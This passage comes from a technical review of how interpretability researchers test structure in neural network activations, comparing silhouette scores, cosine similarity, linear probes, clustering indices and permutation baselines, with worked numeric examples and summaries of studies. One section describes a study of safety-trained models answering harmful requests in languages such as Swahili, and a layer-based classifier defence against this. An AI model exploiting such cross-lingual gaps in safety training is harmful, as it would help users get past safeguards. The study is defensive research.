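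Other methods can still find the groups. In *Merging Modal Clusters via Significance Assessment* (2026), k-means failed on a similar dataset of three rings because the rings have the same centre. DBSCAN, an algorithm that joins points through densely filled regions, recovered the rings perfectly, but only with settings carefully chosen for that purpose.

Long straight groups cause the same problem. If two very thin, parallel strips of points are each 10 units long and 1 unit apart, the correct division into two strips scores only about 0.08. The score is low because most points in the same strip are several units apart, while the other strip is only 1 unit away. Cutting both strips across the middle, which puts half of each strip in each group, scores about 0.59, so a researcher who picked the division with the higher score would pick the wrong one.

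Merging groups that lie near each other also tends to raise the silhouette score. Suppose there are three groups. Points in the same group are 1 unit apart, and two of the groups are 2 units from each other and 10 from the third. Points in the two neighbouring groups score (2 − 1)/2, or 0.5. If these two groups are merged, the mean distance inside the merged group is about 1.5, but the nearest other group is now 10 units away, so the same points score 0.85. A model that represented physics and chemistry separately, but both far from poetry, could therefore appear to represent only two topics.

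Teng and colleagues found that this effect was strongest when group sizes were very unequal. They simulated networks with three communities, in which two nodes had a 60% chance of being linked if they were in the same community and a 10% chance otherwise. When the communities were equal in size, the silhouette score was highest for three groups in all 200 simulations. When one community held 80% of the nodes, the score was never highest for three groups, usually because merging the two small communities raised it. In another setting with unequal communities, the score was highest for three groups in 71% of simulations, but the groups mostly didn't match the true communities (the median adjusted Rand index was 0.29).

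In these networks, a pair of nodes either had a link or didn't. Activations are more like the study's fully connected networks, in which every pair of nodes had a link and the links varied in strength. Unequal community sizes did no harm in the fully connected networks unless the range of link strengths within communities overlapped with the range between them. Unequal groups of activations are therefore a reason for caution mainly when the groups are also poorly separated.

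### Why thousands of dimensions lower the score

Consider two round groups in d dimensions, each with a variance of 1 in every dimension, whose centres are a distance D apart. Two members of the same group differ a little in each coordinate, and the squared differences add up to about 2d. This sum grows in proportion to d, but its random variation grows only with the square root of d. In many dimensions the distances within a group are therefore nearly identical. For members of different groups, the squared distance is about 2d + D², so the silhouette score is roughly

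1 − √(2d / (2d + D²))

Each dimension adds 2 on average to the squared distance between two points, whether they are in the same cluster or different ones. The distance D between the centres adds D² only when the points are in different clusters. A silhouette score of 0.5 therefore requires D² = 6d, where d is the number of dimensions. The centres would have to be about 8 standard deviations apart in 10 dimensions, 77 in 1,000 and 157 in 4,096.

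Groups can be distinct at much smaller distances than that. When the centres are 6 standard deviations apart, a boundary halfway between them puts only about one point in 740 on the wrong side, whatever the number of dimensions. With centres 20 standard deviations apart in 1,000 dimensions, the groups have practically no overlap, yet the silhouette score is about 0.09. In 4,096 dimensions, a boundary can separate two groups almost perfectly even though their score is close to 0. By the customary thresholds, both cases would count as having no structure.

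Real activations seldom vary equally in every dimension, so the total variance within the groups takes the place of d in the formula. A single direction with a huge variance unrelated to the groups can lower the score as much as hundreds of ordinary directions. The rogue dimensions that Timkey and van Schijndel described are therefore a problem here too.

*An upper bound on the silhouette evaluation metric for clustering* (Sträng and Dinh, 2025) offers a way to tell whether a silhouette score is low for its dataset. For each point, the method sorts the other points by distance and tries every cut into a near part and a far part. If its cluster has as many other points as the near part, the point's score cannot exceed one minus the ratio of the mean near distance to the mean far distance. The largest of these limits is the point's ceiling, and the average ceiling over all points is a ceiling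 for the whole dataset. If the dataset's ceiling is 0.30, a score of 0.29 is about as good as any clustering could achieve.

For the two groups described earlier, whose squared distances rose from 1 and 4 to 101 and 104, the score and the ceiling are both about 0.015, so no other division would do better. But a high ceiling isn't evidence that groups exist. The evenly filled line has none, yet its ceiling is at least 0.63 because cutting the line in half achieves that score. The average ceiling can also be higher than the score of any actual division, because the best division for one point may rule out the best division for another.

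### Other clustering scores

The Davies–Bouldin index measures how wide groups are compared with the distance between their centres. For each pair of groups, it takes the average distance from members to their own centre in each group, adds the two averages, and divides the sum by the distance between the two centres. The index is the average of each group's highest ratio, and lower values are better.

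The Calinski–Harabasz index divides the spread of the group centres around the overall average by the spread of the points around their own group's centre, with a correction for the numbers of groups and points. Higher values are better, and there is no upper limit. A dataset with ten times as many points in the same arrangement gets a value about ten times as high, so values can't be compared across datasets of different sizes.

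Both indices have the same problems as the silhouette score. The calculations below use 1,000 points for the evenly filled line cut in half and 1,000 for the two groups whose centres are 20 standard deviations apart in 1,000 dimensions.

| Score | Line with no gap | Two separate groups | Better values are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette | 0.63 | 0.09 | higher |
| Davies–Bouldin | 0.5 | about 3.1 | lower |
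| Calinski–Harabasz | about 3,000 | about 100 | higher |

The line with no groups does better than the two real groups on all three scores. The scores measure much the same thing, so agreement among them is weak evidence that groups are real.

Density-based clustering validation (DBCV), introduced in 2014, links the points of each group into a chain or tree of neighbours. It then compares the sparsest link within the group with the smallest distance to another group, using distances adjusted for the local density of points. The result runs from −1 to 1. Three clean rings score well, because each ring has short links all the way round and wide gaps on either side. The line cut in half scores about 0, because the gap at the cut is no wider than any other. DBCV is therefore a better choice for curved or elongated groups, but it still relies on distances, which become similar to one another in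 thousands of dimensions.

### Scores computed on the plot

A silhouette score computed on the coordinates of a reduced plot measures how compact and separate the plotted clusters are, which readers can already see. If the plotting method created or widened a gap, that gap also raises the score. A score computed on the original vectors can be low even when the plot shows clear clusters, so it can serve as a check on the plot.

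Bergam and colleagues showed that datasets with very different silhouette scores can produce the same t-SNE plot, so no calculation on the plotted points can recover the original score.

PCA raises the score more predictably, by leaving out dimensions in which the groups don't differ. If the two groups in the earlier 1,000-dimensional example have enough points for PCA to find the direction between their centres, they score about 0.91 on the first two components, 0.55 on the first 50 and 0.09 on all 1,000. A researcher could call the same groups strong, reasonable or absent by changing the number of components, so a score computed after PCA means little unless the researcher states how many were kept and why.

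If the score on the original vectors is low, the activations do not differ more between groups than within them, but the groups may still be distinct along some direction.

### Comparing scores across representations

Biologists have used silhouette scores on labelled data for years, but Rautenstrauch and Ohler (2025) argue in *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking* that the results are unreliable. When biologists measure gene activity in single cells, samples from different laboratories show technical differences called batch effects. Various methods convert the measurements into shorter vectors that should keep cell types apart while mixing the samples. To compare these methods, researchers often compute one silhouette score with the cell types as labels, which should be high, and another with the samples as labels, which should be near 0. Rautenstrauch and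 Ohler found the second kind of score in 66 publications in Nature Portfolio journals alone.

A score near 0 doesn't show that all the samples have mixed, because b uses only the nearest other group. Suppose samples 1 and 2 overlap completely, as do samples 3 and 4, but the two pairs lie far apart. Every cell then has another sample as close as its own and scores about 0, as if all four had mixed. Rautenstrauch and Ohler tested this arrangement on 24,704 bone marrow cells in four samples from two sites, and versions of the data with stronger batch effects got better scores on the usual measure. In a breast tissue dataset, the usual measure ranked the versions in reverse order, while in a lung dataset it ranked them correctly. Replacing b with the mean distance to cells in all the other samples gave the right order in every dataset they tried.

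Scores with cell types as labels had a different weakness. They are higher for round, compact groups, so one method can score higher than another because its vectors form rounder groups, even if it keeps the cell types no more distinct. In the bone marrow data, these scores were almost the same for uncorrected and poorly corrected vectors, although they gave the expected order for the breast tissue, where the cell types were well separated. The adjusted Rand index ranked the methods more reliably. Comparing silhouette scores between two layers of a language model, or between two models, has the same problem, because each set of activations has its own shape and spread.

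### Language and meaning in the layers of a model

In *LASA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used silhouette scores to find the layers where a language model's activations reflect a question's meaning more than its language. They wanted to explain why models given safety training in English, Chinese and Korean still answered harmful requests in languages such as Swahili.

Yang and colleagues translated a set of questions into several languages, recorded the activations at every layer and computed two scores from them. For the language score, they grouped the activations by language, so that all the Swahili questions belonged together. For the question score, they grouped each question with its translations. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the language score was high in the early layers, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end, while the question score rose and then fell. Yang and colleagues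 use the term "semantic bottleneck" for the layer where the question score exceeds the language score by the most.

This was layer 14 of 32 in the Llama model, or 44% of the way through. In six Qwen models, it was between 45% and 68% of the way through. The Llama pattern stayed nearly the same when translations by Google Translate or NLLB, an open model from Meta, replaced those by GPT-4o, so features specific to GPT-4o's translations probably don't explain it.

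The study also made t-SNE plots, in which the dots clustered by language in the early and late layers and by question in the middle layers. The silhouette scores are a valid test of those patterns because they use the original activations and labels that existed beforehand. Comparing the two scores within one layer is also safer than tracking either score across layers, because both scores in a layer depend on the same distances.

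The exact position of the peak is less certain. Grouping by question gives many small groups, each with one member per language, while grouping by language gives a few large groups, each with one member per question. When there are many small groups, a point is often closer by chance to some other group than to its own, so random labels tend to score below 0, rather than close to 0 as they do with a few large groups. The size of this effect can change from layer to layer, and shuffling the labels at each layer would measure it. The language score could also be low if each language overlapped with just one other, as with the cell samples, so a low score doesn't show that all the languages have merged, and Swahili might still lie far from English.

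Yang and colleagues have separate evidence that the middle layers are useful. They trained a small classifier to recognise harmful requests from the activations at one layer and used its output to guide the model's answers. Harmful requests succeeded 2.8% of the time on average with the classifier at layer 14, compared with 8.0% with it at the final layer and 24.7% in the original model. They tried only four other layers, two near the input and two near the output, so the experiment supports choosing a layer around the middle but can't show that layer 14 is better than its neighbours.

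## Why do the three tests disagree about the same activations?

A linear probe can put all its weight on one direction and none on the rest, but cosine similarity and the silhouette score count every direction in which the activations vary. A probe can therefore separate two groups almost perfectly even when both of the other scores are close to zero.

### Two clouds in 4,096 dimensions

Suppose a model's activations form two clouds of equal size in 4,096 dimensions, with centres 10 apart. Within each cloud, the coordinates are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1.

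| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Errors of the best flat boundary | about 3 in 10 million |
| Accuracy of a difference-of-means probe trained on 20 labelled points | about 95% |
| Silhouette score | about 0.006 |
| Mean cosine within a group, measured from the midpoint between the centres | about +0.006 |
| Mean cosine between the groups, measured from the same midpoint | about −0.006 |
| Silhouette score in a plane through both centres | about 0.8 |

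The best boundary is the hyperplane halfway between the centres and perpendicular to the line joining them. Each centre lies 5 standard deviations from it, so about 3 in 10 million normally distributed points fall on the wrong side. The other 4,095 directions don't affect the classification, because the boundary gives them no weight.

A real probe has to estimate this direction from examples. The simplest kind uses the arrow from one group's sample average to the other's and puts the boundary at the midpoint. With ten points from each group, sampling noise adds about 4,096 × 2/10, or 819, to the true arrow's squared length of 100. The learned arrow is about 30 long, and its cosine with the true one is only 0.33, an angle of about 71 degrees. But the groups' centres are still 3.3 standard deviations apart along the learned arrow, enough to classify about 95% of new points correctly.

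So a probe can be accurate even if its direction is far from the best one. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) used two methods to find directions in language models answering medical questions, one based on probe weights and the other on contrasts between groups of activations. The cosine similarity between the two methods' vectors was only 0.23 to 0.54, but they were almost equally accurate at telling three kinds of failure apart (51.2% and 51.5%, when chance was about one in three).

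As in the earlier high-dimensional examples, the distances are nearly equal, about 90.5 between two points from the same cloud and about 91.1 between two from different clouds. The silhouette score is the relative difference, only 0.6%, but with a thousand points in each cloud, practically every point would have a positive score, because averaging over so many distances removes most of the noise.

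The cosines work out in much the same way. Measured from the midpoint between the clouds, an activation has a squared length of about 4,096 + 25, where the 25 comes from the position of its cloud's centre. Two points in the same cloud share only that part, so their cosine averages 25/4,121, or about 0.006. Points in different clouds average about −0.006. The cosine of an individual pair varies by about 0.016 either way, so a single cosine is poor evidence of whether two points belong to the same cloud.

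In a plane through both centres, only two coordinates vary. Points in the same cloud are then about 1.8 apart on average and points in different clouds about 10.1, so the silhouette score rises to about 0.8. Given enough points, PCA would find such a plane, because the variance along the line between the centres is 1 + 5², or 26, compared with 1 in every direction perpendicular to it. A PCA plot of a few thousand of these activations would show two clearly separated clusters while keeping less than 1% of the variance. The clusters would be real, and neither that percentage nor the silhouette score in the full space would be a good reason to dismiss them.

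### How far apart the centres have to be

Nearest neighbours fall somewhere between a boundary and a silhouette score. Take one activation and compare its distances to two others, one from its own cloud and one from the other cloud. A theorem by Vandaele, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse Revisited*, gives the probability that the point from its own cloud is closer. For two round clouds like these, with d dimensions and centres a distance D apart, it is approximately

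Φ(D² / √(12d + 8D²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. In the example, z is 100/223.5, or 0.45, and the probability is about 67%.

Vandaele and colleagues show that as the number of dimensions d increases, neighbours remain reliable so long as D² grows faster than the square root of d, even though all the distances become nearly equal. Nearly equal distances therefore don't show that neighbours are meaningless, though many researchers take them as a sign of this.

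In 4,096 dimensions, the centres have to be about 19 apart for a point to be closer to a random point from its own cloud than to one from the other cloud 95% of the time. That distance is between the 6 needed for a good boundary and the 157 needed for a silhouette score of 0.5. Even if the activations varied in only 500 dimensions, clouds with centres between 6 and about 55 apart would have a good boundary but a silhouette score below 0.5.

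### Many small directions or a few large ones

In the two-cloud example, points vary most along the direction between the centres, but the variance in thousands of other directions adds up to more. A few high-variance directions can also hide groups, as in the earlier PCA example. Suppose that 20 of the other coordinates have a variance of 100 instead of 1 in both clouds. A PCA plot then shows one blob. The best boundary is as accurate as before, but the accuracy of the probe trained on 20 points falls from about 95% to about 60%, because its arrow now includes noise from the high-variance coordinates.

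This agrees with the theory of learning from few examples in *Unraveling the geometry of visual relational reasoning* (2025), in which errors fall when the centres are further apart, when each group spreads over more dimensions, and when less of the spread lies along the line between the centres. In the changed example, much of the spread is concentrated in 20 dimensions.

The number of labels a probe needs can help distinguish a trained network from a random one. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, show that a wide enough network with random weights can support an accurate linear probe when there is plenty of training data. But *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* reports that classifiers trained on only a few pictures of two new kinds of object did very well using a trained network's activations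 and poorly using a random network's.

Kutluozen and colleagues use a measure called reverse predictivity, which is the share of the activations' total variance that a linear regression explains when it predicts the activations from the label. A probe does the reverse, predicting the label from the activations. For the two clouds, reverse predictivity is 25/4,121, or about 0.6%.

The ceiling for the groups' share of the variance is the share held by the same number of leading principal components. In the original clouds, the groups account for 25/4,121 of the variance and the ceiling is 26/4,121, so the groups reach 96% of it. With the 20 large coordinates, the ceiling rises and the groups reach only 25% of it. The ratio can therefore distinguish a group difference that is small but larger than the variation in any other direction from one that is hidden by directions with more variance.

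Kutluozen and colleagues tested reverse predictivity in a simulation with two known quantities. Linear regressions recovered both quantities almost perfectly from three networks with 1,024 outputs, but reverse predictivity was about 0.2 for a random network, 0.78 for a trained one and 0.99 for one trained with a penalty on large weights. They also tested DINOv3, a vision model from Meta, on drawings of people and animals. Regressions on its activations explained 88% of the variance in the figures' positions, while the positions explained only 18% of the variance in the activations.

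A quantity can be important even if its share is small. Reverse predictivity is also low if the activations follow the quantity closely along a curve, because the regression is linear.

### Thirty personas in three chat models

Sun and colleagues compared probes and cosine neighbours in chat models. They wrote 30 personas that differed in formality, expertise, emotion and subject area, and had Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B each play every persona in four conversations on each of five topics. This produced 600 conversations per model, with 15 replies in each. They recorded the activation at the last token before each reply and tried to identify the persona from it. They kept all the activations from a conversation together in either the training set or the test set.

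They compared a linear probe with a vote among the ten training activations that had the highest cosine similarity to the test activation. They repeated the vote in two ten-dimensional subspaces. One, the supervised subspace, consisted of the ten directions that best summarised the probe's weights for all 30 personas. The other, the PCA subspace, consisted of the first ten principal components. The scores are AUROCs at the deepest layer recorded in each model, averaged over the personas.

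| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.972 | 0.733 | 0.804 |
| Cosine neighbours, all dimensions | 0.771 | 0.556 | 0.574 |
| Cosine neighbours, supervised subspace | 0.909 | 0.661 | 0.709 |
| Cosine neighbours, PCA subspace | 0.749 | 0.519 | 0.537 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The supervised subspace closed between 59% and 69% of the gap. The PCA subspace made the results slightly worse, and no number of components from 1 to 50 improved on the full space. PCA would have helped with the two clouds, because the difference between the groups was the leading direction. The directions that distinguish personas seem to have little variance. In Llama, ten such directions accounted for about 4% of the activations' squared length, judging by figures in the paper.

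The anisotropy corrections described earlier changed Sun and colleagues' neighbour scores by about 0.005 at most, and replacing cosine with ordinary distance changed them by less than 0.02. Sun and colleagues don't report neighbour scores for the full space after standardising each coordinate, the most reliable correction in Timkey and van Schijndel's comparison. But standardising before PCA didn't improve their scores, so standardising alone probably wouldn't close the gap.

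Part of the gap between the probe and the neighbour vote may come from the scoring. The probe gives every persona a graded score, but ten neighbours can vote for at most ten personas, so at least 20 of the 30 score zero for every test activation. AUROC counts ties as half right, which pulls the neighbour vote's AUROC towards 0.5. This can't explain why the supervised subspace did better than the full space, because both used the same kind of vote.

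Each persona had its own system prompt, a fixed block of instructions that stayed in the model's context, and the same prompts appeared in the training and test conversations. The probe may therefore have recognised the wording of the prompts as well as the character the model was playing. That would weaken a claim about personas but not the comparison between methods, because every method had the same chance to use the wording.

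### Where the gap nearly disappears

Sun and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,000 single sentences from SST-5, a dataset with five levels of sentiment. The probe's lead over cosine neighbours was only 0.029 to 0.091, compared with about 0.18 to 0.23 for the personas. The supervised subspace lowered the neighbour scores by 0.024 for Llama and 0.063 for Mistral, and raised them by 0.013 for Qwen.

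The number of labels does not explain this. With the personas grouped by emotion, which also gave five labels, the supervised subspace raised the scores by 0.095, 0.130 and 0.154. The persona dataset was about nine times as large, but cutting it to 1,000 activations only reduced the improvements to 0.081, 0.046 and 0.077. The two datasets differ in many other ways, including the long context and the fixed prompts, and the study doesn't establish which of these matters.

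### The criteria that failed

Before the analysis, Sun and colleagues set limits on how much the results could change during a conversation. They required the supervised subspace's improvement over the full space to change by no more than 0.05 between the first and fifteenth replies. Llama exceeded this limit with a change of 0.053, while Qwen and Mistral met it with changes of 0.008 and 0.017.

But those two models showed almost no improvement even at the first reply (−0.005 for Qwen and −0.003 for Mistral), so it must also have been close to zero at the fifteenth. The clear improvements in the main results come from pooling all the replies. One likely reason for the difference is that a single turn provides only about ten training activations per persona, which makes the probe's directions very noisy, as in the example with 20 labelled points.

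They also fixed a set of ten directions using all the replies together and measured how well neighbours in that space identified the persona at each turn. This score could change by at most 0.03. Llama's fell from 0.942 to 0.871 and Mistral's from 0.734 to 0.675, so both failed, while Qwen's stayed at 0.643. The personas therefore became harder to tell apart in Llama and Mistral, even though the share of squared length along the ten directions changed by at most 0.7 percentage points in any model, well within its limit of 5 points.

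Sun and colleagues planned a further experiment on activations from before the first user message, but only if the improvement failed to stay steady across turns. They report that this condition was not met, despite Llama's narrow failure, apparently because the gap did not grow steadily during the conversation. They therefore did not run the experiment.

The results are good evidence that cosine neighbours can miss information that a probe finds, but much weaker evidence that the gap stays constant through a conversation.

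### Low silhouette scores and recoverable groups

A clustering algorithm can recover groups even when their silhouette score is low. In *Isotropy Cliffs*, Coskun, Rottach and colleagues (2026) had five language models answer multiple-choice science questions, recorded the activation at the end of each question, and grouped the activations by the letter of the correct answer. Just after the layer where these groups emerged, the silhouette scores were only 0.07 to 0.27, which is weak at best by the usual thresholds. But when they ran k-means with four clusters and no labels, the adjusted Rand index against the correct answers was between 0.39 and 0.88. For Llama-3.1-8B, the silhouette score was 0.11 and the index was 0.62.

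The labels may have lowered the silhouette scores somewhat. If a model is about to answer B when the correct answer is A, its activation probably lies among those for B, but its label is A.

The tests can also disagree because they measure different levels of detail. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (Iyer, Koyejo and Shani, 2026) asked seven models to name the emotion in 36,308 Reddit comments, which people had labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral. When k-means split the activations into 2 to 35 groups, the silhouette score was highest for two groups in every model. Those two groups mostly separated positive from negative comments, with a balanced accuracy of 78% to 84%.

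When k-means sorted the activations into 28 groups, the groups matched the 28 labels poorly. Their adjusted mutual information with the labels, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match, peaked at 0.17 to 0.21. Linear probes on the same activations had macro F1 scores (an average that counts every label equally, however rare) of 0.36 to 0.40. A classifier that always answered "neutral" would have scored about 0.02.

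The models' activations therefore contain a good deal of information about finer emotions, although the distances between them mostly reflect whether an emotion is positive or negative. Some finer distinctions may be missing, because a probe can reach 0.40 by recognising the easy emotions. Iyer and colleagues did not separately test whether probes could tell apart close pairs such as fear and nervousness.

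### What labels add to a probe

A linear probe can succeed even when the classes don't form clusters. It can separate the two labeled halves of the single round cloud described earlier, but a density-based clustering algorithm could not find that division, because it has no labels and needs a sparser region between two dense ones. The cloud is a counterexample to the statement in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) that a successful probe implies that the classes "form clusters".

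Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, compared these approaches on 90,000 photographs from 300 classes. The clustering algorithm estimated the density of activations around each point and identified peaks, keeping two peaks separate only if the region between them was significantly less dense. Doimo then used the adjusted Rand index to measure how well the resulting groups matched the classes, and trained linear probes on the same layers.

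In ResNet152, an image classifier with 152 layers, probe accuracy rose almost steadily from layer to layer. It peaked around layer 124 for telling animals from objects, but only at the end of the network for telling the 300 classes apart. In both cases, the groups found by clustering began to match the labels at about the point where the probe stopped improving. So for most of the network, a probe could extract more and more information about the classes even though the density of the activations did not reveal them.

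The delay between when a probe can read a label and when the activations cluster by it depends on the network, and it was shorter in a Vision Transformer. Clusters there began to match the animal and object labels around block 7 and the 300 classes around block 13, a few blocks before the probes reached their best accuracy.

Clustering also showed that around layer 124 of ResNet152, animals and objects had separated but the individual classes had not. In later layers, the two large groups broke up. Probe accuracy for animals and objects stayed at its maximum from layer 124 to the output, so it could not distinguish these stages.

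Nearest-neighbour and clustering scores can also disagree, as they did for Image GPT, a network trained without labels. At layer 20, about 35% of a photograph's 30 nearest neighbours belonged to its own class, compared with about 0.3% expected by chance. But the adjusted Rand index for the 300 classes was close to 0 at every layer. Many medium-sized clusters contained almost only animals or almost only objects, so nearby photographs were often related even though they did not form one group per class.

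### When the tests agree

The tests often agree when only the distance between the groups changes. *Scaling Up Deep Clustering Methods Beyond ImageNet-1K* (2024) measured how well a single image network separated different sets of classes, and found that probe accuracy was strongly correlated with both the silhouette score and the Davies–Bouldin index (R² above 0.98). Moving the centres of the two clouds apart likewise improves every score.

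Different models also differ in the other directions, so probes and cosine similarity can rank them in opposite orders. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) compared versions of a model that processes images and text. Versions with higher probe accuracy did better on a visual benchmark (a correlation of +0.98), while those with higher cosine alignment did worse (−0.94), although both were measured on the same hidden states. Probe accuracy at another point in the same models had a correlation of only +0.20 with the benchmark score.

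### Combinations of results and what to test next

Most combinations of results from the three tests are consistent with more than one geometry of the activations. In the table below, "neighbours" means nearest neighbours in the original activation space, and probe scores are measured on held-out examples.

| Results | Geometries that could produce them | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Probe high, silhouette near 0, groups visible in a PCA plot | Distinct groups among thousands of small, unrelated variations | Histogram of probe scores; silhouette on a number of components fixed in advance |
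| Probe high, silhouette near 0, no groups in a PCA plot | Distinct groups hidden by a few large directions, or one unbroken cloud that the label divides | Histogram of probe scores; reverse predictivity compared with its ceiling |
| Probe and silhouette high, cosines almost the same within and between groups | Groups that differ mainly in length, or a large vector shared by all activations | Compare the lengths; centre the activations and recompute the cosines |
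| Linear probe low, neighbours mostly share a label | A curved boundary, or several small clumps per label | Nonlinear probe; density-based clustering |
| Silhouette high for groups found by an algorithm, probe low for the label | Groups based on something else, such as topic or length | Compare the groups with other labels |
| Silhouette high, density-based clustering finds one group | An unbroken line or strip cut into pieces | Histogram along the first principal component |
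| Silhouette highest for a few groups, probe separates many labels | Small groups nested in large ones, or labels that shade into one another | Repeat the tests within each large group; train probes on close pairs |
| Probe weights and differences in means give different angles between two concepts | Much more variance in some directions than in others, or too few examples | Recompute each direction on separate halves of the data; compare the angles after whitening |
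| All scores low | No information at this layer and position, a complicated boundary, or too few examples | Other layers and positions; nonlinear probe; more examples |
| All scores high | Compact groups that are far apart, because of the label or of a confounding feature such as length | New examples matched on the suspected feature |

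## What must a score beat before it counts as confirmation?

A score counts as confirmation only if the same procedure does clearly worse on data without the claimed structure. The score on such data is the null baseline, and the right baseline depends on what else could have produced the result. A probe accuracy of 90%, compared with 50% on shuffled labels, is still weak evidence if a probe that detects only the topic would also get 90%. Some tests can't fail, because the researcher derived the groups from the same activations used in the test.

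### Null baselines from weakest to strongest

The weakest baseline replaces the activations with the same number of random vectors of the same dimension d. It shows what high dimension alone produces, such as cosine similarities of about 1/√d in magnitude. But real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so nearly every statistic computed on them differs from its value for random vectors. Beating this baseline therefore shows little more than that the activations aren't random vectors.

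Shuffling the labels is a better test. It leaves the activations and group sizes unchanged, so neither the shape of the cloud nor an uneven split can explain why the real labels score higher than shuffled ones. But shuffling also breaks any link that runs through a confounding feature, so the real labels can score higher because of that feature alone.

Suppose that 90% of the chemistry statements in a dataset are true and 90% of the history statements are false, with equal numbers of each. A probe that detects only the topic scores 90% on the real labels and about 50% on labels shuffled across the whole dataset. If the researcher shuffles labels only within each topic, chemistry statements remain 90% true, so the topic probe still scores 90% and no longer beats the baseline. Lee's study of Gemma 3 shuffled labels this way within families of related puzzles. The method only controls for features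 that the researcher thought to match, so statement length could still explain the result if it varies within topics.

For groups found by an algorithm, the strongest of these baselines is synthetic data with no groups. The researcher draws points from a single normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the activations, then runs the clustering again. The resulting score is what the overall shape of the activations would produce without any groups.

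Data without groups can have a high silhouette score. If points follow a normal distribution along a single line and k-means cuts them in half, the score is about 0.55, close to the 0.63 of the evenly filled line. A score of 0.57 for nearly one-dimensional activations would therefore not be evidence of groups. A low score can also be evidence of groups if the baseline is even lower. The two clouds in 4,096 dimensions had a silhouette score of about 0.006, far too low to count as clustering by the usual thresholds. With far more points than dimensions, a matched cloud without groups would score about 0.004, and the difference would be easy to detect.

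| Baseline | What stays the same | What beating it rules out | What could still explain the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | Numbers of points and dimensions | An effect of high dimensions alone | Uneven variance, confounding features |
| Shuffled labels | All activations, group sizes | A chance match between labels and activations | Any feature correlated with the label |
| Labels shuffled within matched families | The same, plus each family's mix of labels | Differences between families | Features that vary within families |
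| Synthetic data with matched mean and covariance | The cloud's centre and its spread in every direction | Groups that an algorithm cuts from an ordinary elongated cloud | Curves, outliers and other shapes without groups |

A baseline also has to remove the structure being tested. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) clustered the image patches that most strongly activate a neuron and computed silhouette scores. For the baseline, they applied the same random rotation to all the patch vectors. Rotation leaves every distance and cosine unchanged, so the rotated data contain the same clusters and should get the same score. Yet they report that this part of their index perfectly separates real neurons in one layer from the baseline. The rotation they describe can't produce that result, so the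 result is not evidence that the clusters are real.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists other baselines that change the network instead of the data. One is a network with random weights, which a later section covers.

### Computing a permutation p-value

A permutation test measures how often shuffled labels do as well as the real ones. The researcher computes the real score, shuffles the labels, repeats the whole analysis and records the new score. After m shuffles, b of them have scored at least as high as the real labels, and the p-value is

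p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

If 12 of 999 shuffles match or beat the real score, p is (12 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.013. The added 1s count the real labelling, which is also one of the possible arrangements. If labels and activations are unrelated, the real score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 scores, so it comes first one time in 1,000. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) shows that the formula is exact when every shuffle gives a different arrangement and none repeats the original.

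Many programs compute b/m instead. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) points out that this usually understates the p-value by about 1/m and can give exactly zero, which is impossible if one of the arrangements is the real one. The correct formula gives Lee's p-value of 0.0175, from 1,999 shuffles, if 34 of them do as well as the real labels, since (34 + 1)/(1,999 + 1) = 0.0175.

The shuffles have to preserve the dataset's structure. Suppose a test set has 100 statements with five paraphrases each, and a probe treats all paraphrases of a statement alike. Its accuracy will typically differ from 50% by about 5 points by chance, because there are only 100 independent statements. Shuffling all 500 labels separately would suggest a typical difference of about 2 points and make an ordinary result look unusual. The researcher should instead shuffle the labels between statements and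 give all five paraphrases of a statement the same new label.

Each shuffle must also repeat every choice the researcher made using the scores. If the real result is the best of 35 layers, each shuffled result should be the best of 35 layers too. In a 2009 study that shows why, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions shown. They had tested a great many spots without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a 2025 paper named after that study, tested something similar in a BERT model with random weights. It recorded the model's activations for 300 sentences from film reviews and compared every principal component at every layer with the sentiment of the sentences. Several components passed the usual threshold of p < 0.05, as one test in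 20 does by chance.

A p-value doesn't measure the size of an effect. With enough data, a probe that is right 51% of the time can score higher than it does on every shuffled set of labels, so researchers should report the real score and the baseline score as well as the p-value.

### Animals, emotions and nonsense

A dispute about how language models represent categories shows how much can depend on the baseline. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) studied the output matrix of Gemma-2B, which has a row of 2,048 numbers for each of 256,000 tokens. They estimated a vector for each concept, such as "animal" or "bird", from the rows for the words that belong to it.

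Their theory starts from what a concept vector should do. Adding the "animal" vector to the model's final state should make animal words more likely, but it shouldn't favour mammals over birds. The difference between a mammal word's logit and a bird word's logit must therefore stay the same, so the "animal" vector must be at right angles to the difference between their rows. From this Park and colleagues derive that a parent concept's vector is at right angles to the step from parent to child:

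animal · (bird − animal) = 0

They also derive that the vectors for a natural set of categories, such as mammal, bird and fish, form a simplex (a triangle for three categories), though not necessarily one with equal sides. Plots of Gemma's word vectors showed both patterns.

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that both patterns, right angles and simplices, are trivial in high dimensions. They ran the same code on emotion words and on five nonsense categories, each a list of about 100 unrelated objects. The nonsense lists also produced both patterns, and so did the animal words when they replaced the trained output matrix with random numbers.

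The simplices would appear with almost any lists of words. Three points form a triangle unless they lie on one straight line, and four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane. Here each point is the average of the word vectors in one list, and such averages practically never line up that exactly.

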